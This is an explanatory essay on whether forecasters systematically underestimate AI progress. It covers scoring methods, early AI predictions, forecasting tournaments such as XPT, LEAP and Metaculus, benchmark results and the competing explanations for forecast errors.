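# Do forecasters systematically underestimate the pace of AI progress?

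## How AI forecasts are scored, and why the answer is disputed

AI forecasts assign probabilities, numbers or dates to future AI capabilities and their consequences. Computer scientists have made such forecasts informally since the 1950s, but a stricter practice has spread in recent years. An organiser writes a question with a deadline and a rule for settling it, forecasters commit to probabilities, and after the deadline anyone can compare the answers with what happened. Enough deadlines have passed since 2021 to ask whether AI forecasters have a systematic bias, meaning they err in the same direction across many independent questions. The usual suspicion is that they expect too little progress. People who know the record well still disagree, partly because different groups forecast different things and partly because misses are harder to count than they seem.

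### Who forecasts, and what

Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy, mostly on short-range geopolitical questions. Organisers recruit domain experts for their professional knowledge of a subject, here usually AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, has asked both groups the same questions. It did this first in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, and has done it since 2025 in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel, a three-year survey that also polls the public.

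Online crowds make forecasts on sites such as Metaculus, which combines them into a community prediction. Academic surveys reach far more AI researchers, but respondents only fill in a questionnaire and are neither rewarded for accuracy nor penalized for errors. Scenario writers publish a story with specific dates and checkable numbers. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, released in April 2025.

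Most of the forecasts we can already check concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems for AI systems. Forecasters predict the state of the art, meaning the best score any system will have reached by a given date. For example, LEAP panellists predicted scores on a set of hard programming problems. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The panel also forecast a real-world effect, the share of new hires at the top 15 technology companies who have a year's experience or less. Forecasts of this kind can also be checked clearly, but many things besides AI affect the result.

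Arrival dates are the third target and the most quoted. They usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one large survey of AI researchers the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines, it was 2116. A single forecaster's median is the value they think the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and a group's median is the middle member's answer. The two milestones sound similar but their dates are 69 years apart, so no AGI date should be quoted without its definition. Sarma and colleagues also complain that the field has few resolved forecasts to calibrate against, which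 will remain true of arrival dates until the milestones are reached.

### Detecting bias

A good forecast of a number is a probability distribution. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures time horizon as the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. An outcome of 40 hours would therefore fall at about the 80th percentile of her distribution.

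Where a single outcome falls in a forecaster's distribution reveals very little, but a pattern appears over many outcomes. Statisticians have a standard way to look for it. For each question, they take the forecaster's cumulative distribution F and the outcome y, and compute u = F(y), the probability the forecaster gave to a value no higher than the true one. If the forecasts are sound, the values of u spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of the outcomes fall in each tenth of the distribution. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the discipline, lists the ways forecasts can fail this test. Outcomes pile up at both ends when the forecaster's ranges are too narrow, and in the middle when they are too wide. Bias tilts the histogram of u to one side, typically into a triangle, according to *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022). For yes-or-no questions, the equivalent check is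 calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events that a forecaster gives a 70% probability should occur.

A simpler version uses only the medians. If a forecaster is unbiased, whether each outcome beats the median forecast is like a coin toss, so the chance that 15 or more of 20 outcomes beat it is about 2%. The chance is about 4% if 15 or more misses in the other direction would also count as evidence of bias. A result of 15 out of 20 therefore looks like decent evidence of bias.

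This depends, though, on the 20 outcomes being independent. If a single technical advance raised all 20 scores together, the forecaster missed only one thing, and a single surprise has a one-half chance of being on the high side. Partial dependence weakens the evidence almost as much. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average of n errors carries about as much information as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is equivalent to 1.9 independent questions.

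Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, ran the percentile test on a set of 111 questions commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, 69 of which had resolved by June 2023. The outcomes as a whole were spread evenly, with no sign of bias. But when the questions were sorted by subject, the crowd had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. An even spread can therefore hide opposite biases that cancel out. Sorting by subject also leaves fewer questions in each group, and those questions are more alike. Prieto attributed the biggest misses on computing power to spikes in the price of graphics chips, probably caused by pandemic supply problems and cryptocurrency mining, so several forecasts were wrong for the same reason.

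### Reading changes of mind

Forecasts can also be checked for bias before their outcomes are known, because people revise them. If a forecaster is unbiased, the expected change in their probability for an event by a fixed year, say AGI by 2040, should be zero, taking into account both the size and the likelihood of each possible change. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and is about to open the newspaper. Their probability will almost certainly rise by one point, but there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the expected change is zero. It follows that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their own probability will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. A steady rise on one question is therefore weak evidence of bias, while large rises across many unrelated questions,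 with few falls to offset them, are much stronger evidence.

A median arrival date doesn't obey this rule, which makes it harder to interpret. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a constant 5% chance each year. At the start of 2021, the median date is the middle of 2034, thirteen and a half years away. If the event hasn't happened by the start of 2026, the median wait is still thirteen and a half years, so the median date has moved to the middle of 2039, although the forecaster has learned nothing about the pace of progress. The probability of the event by the end of 2040 has also dropped, from 64% to 54%. This drop doesn't show bias either, because it was balanced by a 23% chance that the event would happen in those five years and raise the probability to 100%.

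Forecasters who treat each year without AGI as evidence see their predicted dates move later even faster. In the method that Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* explains, each calendar year since 1956 without AGI can count as a failed trial, for a total of 65 by 2021, and each failure lowers the estimated chance of AGI in the next year. A median that moves later may therefore reflect only the passage of time, whereas one that moves earlier, as most AGI medians have lately, requires new evidence strong enough to outweigh that effect. The median is also usually well after the most likely single year for an event, because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. The AI Futures Project explained this difference in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* after press coverage of its scenario confused the two dates.

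### From Dartmouth to expert systems

The founders of AI overestimated the pace of progress, whereas forecasters are now suspected of underestimating it. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) proposed that ten men spend two months in the summer of 1956 working on language, abstraction, self-improvement and several other problems. It predicted that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" in that time, and said the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that used the capacity of computers, rather than the capacity itself. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) found little fault with the plan. McCarthy and his colleagues knew computers as well as anyone alive and had divided the problem sensibly, and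 their estimate would have seemed the most reliable one available at the time, but it was far too optimistic.

Herbert Simon, another pioneer and later a Nobel laureate in economics, was bolder. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) recounts a 1957 speech, written with Allen Newell, in which Simon announced that machines that think, learn and create already existed. He predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for a computer to beat a reigning champion in a match. His most famous line is that "machines will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" a man can do. It comes from a 1960 essay about the future of the corporation, though writers generally date it to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book.

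Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many of these quotations to their sources for Open Philanthropy, points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, even thinks the essay's predictions hold up remarkably well. So Simon was overoptimistic about the technology, but he did not expect machines to take over all work by 1980.

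It is less certain that Marvin Minsky made the prediction usually attributed to him. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this. The article, by Brad Darrach, also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a Stanford robot doing things it could not do. But Minsky did publish an optimistic forecast in 1967, when he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would "be substantially solved".

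The statistician I. J. Good's changing forecasts are easier to follow. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" was around 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than the date he had given eight years before.

The boom of the 1980s was a different sort of mistake, which in present-day terms was about AI's effects in the world. It was built on expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's rules for a narrow task. Some were profitable, including one that configured computer orders and was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mostly about commercial value and not about human-level AI, for which he knew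 of only three published individual predictions between 1971 and 1992. Researchers coined the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn of the disappointment they saw coming.

These famous cases are probably not typical. Most early papers gave no dates, and sceptics had less reason to publish one. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. Claude Shannon, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, warned in 1963 that predictions about technology tend to be far too conservative because people assume linear growth when it is exponential.

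Larger collections of forecasts also have problems. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predicted dates for human-level AI and found that they contradicted one another badly. Over a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced their best-known result, that experts' dates look no different from other people's, to a spreadsheet mistake, and both men agreed. Muehlhauser adds that 46 of the 65 individual forecasts in a related collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists and one blogger's interview series.

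Under the percentile test, this history amounts to a handful of observations. The optimists of the 1950s and 1960s knew each other, gave dates without distributions, and shared a belief that solving chess would mean solving intelligence. Still, the history is enough to refute the claim that people always underestimate the pace of AI progress.

### Three readings of the record since 2021

The most popular view today is that forecasters persistently underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, the general public and company leaders over 18 months, and finds that all but the company leaders expected progress to be slower than it was. Cotra decided within two months that her January forecast was much too conservative. Earlier evidence comes from the XPT and from a contest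 that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned in 2021. If this view is right, the next outcomes will again exceed the median forecasts on largely unrelated subjects, even though forecasters have now read about their past misses. The probabilities they give for reaching AI milestones by a fixed year will also keep rising.

Others think the errors depend on what is being forecast and when. Prieto's split by subject is an early example. For 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its survey were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the one clear underestimate was on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, instead separates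 technical predictions, which have held up, from political and cultural ones, which mostly haven't. If errors do depend on subject and timing, the next round of forecasts should look unbiased when all subjects are pooled but biased within individual subjects, with the errors concentrated around particular technical advances.

The remaining possibility is that forecasters have overcorrected for past errors and now overestimate the pace of progress. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that influential forecasts run far ahead of the tasks that AI completes in real work at OpenAI and Google. Earlier promises about self-driving cars are a precedent for such overestimates. If forecasters have overcorrected, progress should start to fall short of the middle of their ranges, especially on arrival dates and real-world effects, and the probabilities they give for fixed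 years should fall over time.

In a 2023 reply to Prieto, Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus turned the disagreement into a forecasting question about the average percentile at which future benchmark outcomes would land. The average would be above 0.5 if the crowd kept underestimating progress, below 0.5 if it overreacted to news of its own bias, and about 0.5 if it was decently calibrated. Prieto was 80% confident that the crowd had underestimated benchmark progress up to then, but expected forecasters to have learned from it already. A harder test of overcorrection is now under way. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably be good enough at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. As recently as August, the most bullish of them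 gave that only an even chance of happening before 2029.

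## The case that forecasters persistently expect too little

The belief that AI forecasters always expect too little comes in large part from a contest Steinhardt commissioned in August 2021. His research group chose four benchmarks and asked forecasters on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate predictions, for a probability distribution over the state of the art on 30 June of each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool covering all four dates, an average of about $80 for each of the 60 to 70 forecasters.

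Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MATH consists of problems from competitions for the best American high-school students, and the model has to write its own answer. When MATH came out in early 2021, the best model solved about 7% of it, while computer science undergraduates solved between 40% and 90%. MATH's creators thought that larger models alone would not get much further. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional level, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had scored 44% on it.

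The Hypermind crowd's median forecasts for June 2022 were 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The results were 50.3% and 67.5%, both outside the crowd's 90% intervals. Cotra notes in a 2023 article on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the crowd had thought even 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. The crowd had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast startlingly high. Video recognition also slightly exceeded the forecast, and only resistance to adversarial images fell below it.

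The MATH result was partly luck. Google published the record score, from a model called Minerva, on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But timing doesn't explain the errors in the crowd's longer forecasts. In 2021 the crowd expected 21% on MATH by June 2023, and the result was 69.6%.

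Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter on some questions. Eli Lifland, who published his own forecasts on the same questions, later estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result without the limit. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast made with software that didn't have the limit. The score reached in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

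The next year Hypermind missed again on MMLU. In July 2022 its median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, and Steinhardt pointed out publicly that combining two existing methods should already give 74.2%. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%, far above the crowd's range. The MATH result fell within the range, and Steinhardt and Metaculus forecast both benchmarks well, so Sarma and colleagues single out the Hypermind forecasters as missing by the widest margin. The contest produced only a handful of results on two tests, and the same improvements in language models raised the scores on both, so on its own it is evidence of one or two large surprises.

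### The XPT and the Mathematical Olympiad

The XPT had a larger and more carefully chosen group of forecasters. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and debated their answers with one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that superforecasters and experts had assigned to the AI outcomes. One of the AI benchmarks, QuALITY, tests understanding of long texts.

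| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' forecasts look poor because all four outcomes occurred. Any one of them alone would be unremarkable, since events with a one-in-four chance happen often. If the four were independent, the chance of all of them occurring would be about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures and about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters'. They were not independent, because similar models produced all four. But however strongly the outcomes were correlated, the chance of all four could not exceed that of the least likely one, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. So the superforecasters did badly on any assumption about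 dependence, while the experts' record is only suggestive.

The superforecasters' first-round answers were even worse. Their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just reached, though they raised it later in the tournament. A similar Metaculus question, Barnett's *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (2021), resolved at 94.8%.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a decade of surprises as one persistent pattern and says that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. That idea goes back to Steinhardt's impression of informal conversations with colleagues in 2022. When experts gave numerical forecasts in the XPT, they were closer to the truth than the superforecasters on all four AI questions. The superforecasters' advantage in geopolitics did not carry over to AI. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups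 were about equally accurate, and on some, such as the cost of green hydrogen, they expected too much progress.

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. One of them, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, scored 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had a well-known disagreement about how AI would advance. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress and gave gold by 2025 a probability below 8%. Yudkowsky, who thought sudden jumps more likely, gave it more than 16%. The result favours Yudkowsky's view, but only by the ratio of the two probabilities, so someone who began undecided between them should now lean towards his by about two to one. Neither of them had thought gold likely. The Metaculus crowd also expected it too late. After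 Minerva, it shortened its forecast for Olympiad gold from ten years to seven, but AI systems took only three.

### LEAP's forecasts of AI capabilities

The members of LEAP had plenty of experience of being wrong about language models, unlike forecasters in 2022, and the panel's design gives them good reason to try hard. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions, five or six a month, usually by giving a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. Experts receive up to $2,000 a year, plus prizes under a scoring rule that rewards people for stating what they believe. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spends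 90.

In the first survey, in the summer of 2025, the panel predicted scores on FrontierMath, a set of original problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. The best score at the time was 19%. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. According to Todd, AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

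Part of that last rise may come from repairs to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and a wrong answer key can cause a correct solution to be marked as a failure. But the repairs can't explain the 40% score, which came six months earlier. Todd, a panel member who was more bullish than most of the others, had expected only 32% by the end of 2026.

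LiveCodeBench Pro is harder to interpret. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on its hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard subset had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved and 53% means eight. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would have about a 1 in 20 chance of solving at least five of them, and with many models taking the test, one could easily do so by luck. Its chance of solving at least eight would be less than 1 in 2,000. The experts' forecast for 2026 was too low either way, but the claim that AI was five years ahead of schedule depends on a very small test.

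The panel forecast METR's time horizon later, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected the longest task that AI could complete with 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public expected 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was most of the increase that experts and superforecasters expected for the year, with more than seven months left.

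Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. Todd reports that they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Of Todd's five formal forecasts, three were within the stated range and two were much too slow. Developments that company leaders expected within six months, by contrast, tended to take six to 18 months. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

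Most of these misses come from one period and could have one cause, the arrival in September 2024 of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has since risen by 14 points a year at the frontier, against 6 for models without this ability. A jump like that would raise scores in mathematics and programming together. It explains low forecasts made before the models appeared, but it is a weaker explanation for the LEAP panel's. The panel made its first forecasts nine months after the models appeared and its time-horizon forecasts 19 months after, so its members had already seen the faster trend and still expected less progress than occurred.

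### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The largest misses concern research mathematics. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an important unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Todd gives the median answer as about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Their proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in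 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Both solutions came less than two years after the survey.

An earlier survey in the same series had also underestimated AI progress. Planned Obsolescence reports that in mid-2022, researchers thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay or answering simple factual questions better than an expert. Within months, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both.

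LEAP's panellists were closer. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked them how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of experts gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

Many of those with high forecasts cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were a year or a year and a half from solving one of the problems. The press later identified it as Navier–Stokes. Sceptics ignored his prediction or dismissed it as corporate talk, and one quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Hassabis was right about the problem and only a few months off on the date, but a different company solved it first.

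The question's resolution rule complicates the comparison. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, at least two years after publication. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Under this rule, a proof published in September 2026 can't count before September 2028, so people who gave 2027 a low probability will probably score well even though AI solved the problem before the deadline. The 20% for 2030 was in effect a forecast about proofs published by the end of 2028.

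That excuses some of the low forecasts, but probably not most of them. If most experts had applied the rule, their median for 2027 would have been close to zero, not 10%. A two-year delay also does little to explain a 40% chance that AI would have contributed to no recognised solution by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027 and attributes the mistake to assuming a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and original discoveries.

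### Why the forecasts came out low

Some forecasters seem to have anchored on the current score. Hypermind displayed the latest value beside each question, and one participant later suspected that this pulled less informed forecasters' predictions down. In three cases, the median forecast was about twice the latest value, which fits that suspicion. MATH stood at 6.9%, and the crowd's forecast for the following June was 12.7%. On LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems, the best models had each solved one of 15, or about 7%, and the median expert predicted 14%. METR's figure was 1.5 hours, and the experts' forecast was 3.4. The forecast periods ranged from eight months to just over a year, and the fields had little in common. Three cases are weak evidence, but a rule of thumb like "it will roughly double" would produce this pattern.

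A mistaken starting figure in one LEAP question led panellists to underestimate AI use at work even though they overestimated its growth. They were told that generative AI assisted with 2% of working hours in the United States, and Todd reports that most expected 4% by the end of 2025, when the true figure was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues note that a newer version of the study behind the 2% put the share at about 4.1% in November 2024. From 4.1%, the share grew by about 40%, while panellists had expected it to double.

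Forecasters may also underestimate progress because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve, rising slowly near zero, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. The natural scale for such a curve is the log-odds of the score p, ln(p / (1 − p)), which turns a steady S-curve into a straight line. On this scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%. Todd admits to overlooking this and treating small gains at low scores as small progress.

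Misjudging the shape of the curve can't be the main explanation, though, because these forecasters got the speed wrong whatever shape they had in mind. The Hypermind crowd's forecasts for MATH in successive years were 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52%, which curve upwards and are nearly straight in log-odds. The crowd had the right kind of curve, but it expected the log-odds to rise by about 0.7 in the first year, and they rose by 2.6. On FrontierMath, the median expert's forecast implies a rise of 2.5 in log-odds over about five and a half years, but the actual rise was 4.2 in little more than one year.

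Forecasters also tend to make their ranges too narrow. Steinhardt thought this was one reason the XPT's experts did worse than they might have, since their ranges on MATH and MMLU were narrower than the superforecasters'. But narrow ranges produce surprises in both directions, so they don't explain why results so often land above the median forecast.

Habit is a more plausible explanation for low forecasts. On most questions in forecasting tournaments, little changes, so forecasters who expect little change usually do well. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual XPT participants, including superforecasters, failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Sceptics on the Millennium question reasoned similarly, pointing out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That base rate describes how fast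 people solve the problems, so it is a poor guide once AI is working on them.

In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench was 20 points too low. Some of the respondents who explained their reasoning had made a related mistake, arguing from how hard the test seemed instead of extending the existing trend. Nardo credits the good technical forecasts of recent years largely to people who took straight lines on logarithmic charts seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. That would not have been enough after 2024, when the trend became steeper. Todd assumed a pace between the old trend and the new one, and his forecast was still too low.

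If habit is the cause, superforecasters should be the most affected, and in 2022 they were. Their expectations have since risen. When LEAP repeated a question about AI's impact on society by 2040, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters who answered both times had raised their expected rating on a ten-level scale by 0.39 in nine months, twice the experts' increase. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert expected.

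Outsiders learn of progress late, and practice won't remove that handicap. One person who took part in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT declined to forecast MMLU after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Everyone else was forecasting from a state of the art that was already out of date. If company leaders have been less prone to underestimate progress, it may be partly because they had already seen the next model.

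## The case that the misses depend on the question and the moment

Forecasters in the Metaculus tournament expected too much on some subjects, so they did not simply expect too little of AI. Seventeen of the 69 resolved questions asked how many papers researchers would post online in fields such as computer vision, and on 15 of them the number fell short of the crowd's median forecast. For natural language processing, the crowd expected about 9,600 papers in the year to January 2022, and researchers posted about 8,100. Prieto attributed this to the crowd betting that exponential growth would continue. The crowd also expected graphics chips to offer about three times the performance per dollar that they actually offered in January 2022. It expected Alphabet, Google's parent company, to be worth 75% more than it actually was in February 2023, after a year in which stock markets slumped.

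The crowd did underestimate progress on another 32 questions, which were about benchmarks. The result landed in the top quarter of the crowd's forecast distribution 15 times, when a well-calibrated crowd would average eight. But none of those 15 forecasts was off by more than about 8%. On COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs, the crowd's median for June 2021 was 57.4 and the result was 58.7. That result fell at the 97th percentile of the crowd's forecast because the crowd had been almost certain that the record would stand. A better system came out about a month after the question closed, in line with the trend of earlier years. On MATH, by contrast, the first result was four times the Hypermind forecast.

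The benchmark errors also shrink as the deadlines get later. Results landed on average at the 77th percentile for June 2021, the 65th for January 2022 and the 47th for February 2023. Three results were at the very bottom of the range people could enter, which distorts their percentiles, but the averages still fall without them, from 77 to 73 to 58. The crowd was most biased on questions with only a few months to run, where it tended to assume that nothing would happen, and it left room for new records when the deadline was almost two years away. The same dozen or so tests recur at each deadline, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it looks more like a mistake about how often records are broken than about how fast AI advances.

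Prieto has doubts about the other half of the pattern, the overestimates. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and have little to do with training AI. Paper counts over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. The tournament also can't show how the crowd behaved once language models had become famous, because almost all the resolved questions had deadlines before OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, or shortly afterwards.

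Forecasts can be unbiased overall and still be poor. Prieto scored the AI forecasts by how much more probability they put on the true outcome than a flat guess across the allowed range would have. On a scale where 1 means twice as much, they averaged 0.70, against 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus. Mühlbacher objected that the comparison is harsh because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before their outcomes were known, which is unusual for the site.

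*An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (2021) found weak evidence that the Metaculus crowd had expected more AI progress than occurred. Prieto found no bias in 34 further questions from a smaller contest in late 2019 and early 2020, whose participants included AI safety experts and top Metaculus forecasters. If forecasters had always underestimated AI progress, these older questions should show some sign of it, but the large misses begin in 2022, with language models.

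### Slow fields and fast ones

Even in 2022, progress on one of the four benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest was slower than the forecasters expected. The benchmark measured how well an image classifier handles adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool it. The Hypermind crowd expected the best system to classify 70.4% of them correctly by June, but the result was 66.6%. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that AI's capabilities were improving faster than its reliability.

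The XPT shows the same unevenness across technologies. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and climate experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The same superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal, so general pessimism about technology can't explain their AI forecasts. In both fields the experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

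One explanation is that the forecasters extrapolated badly in both cases. Hydrogen plants take years to build and need customers, whereas a new training method can raise a test score in an afternoon. But this explanation came after the event, and a sceptic could reasonably object that forecasts of two climate technologies are weak evidence of how people will forecast AI.

### Better forecasts after a bad year

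A more direct test of whether the bias is permanent is how people forecast after noticing it. In July 2022, a little over two weeks after the MATH result astonished him, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The next MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd, which was slightly more bullish on the same day, did slightly better. Steinhardt had listed specific ways models might improve and guessed how much each would add. Most of these improvements happened, although he forgot that bigger models would also learn from more data.

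Two results show that someone who was badly wrong in June could forecast sensibly in July, and that a crowd could too, though they can't prove that anyone is well calibrated. Sarma and colleagues go further, concluding that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year while superforecasters had not. The evidence that the researchers improved is thin, because Steinhardt judged their first-year views from casual conversations and their second-year views from formal XPT forecasts. He guessed that some of the difference came from extra effort, since the XPT paid a little for accuracy, and that some might come from which experts chose to take part.

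At least one XPT participant warned against underestimating progress again, citing the first year of Steinhardt's contest, but the superforecasters' final forecasts were still too low.

### The 2025 forecasts

The best evidence that forecasters can catch up comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Starting in late 2024, it asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI gives the results below. Where a cell has two starting scores, the second is the score after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems, uses its own scale, where 0 is the score of the code the model starts with and 1 is the score of a strong human solution.

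| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
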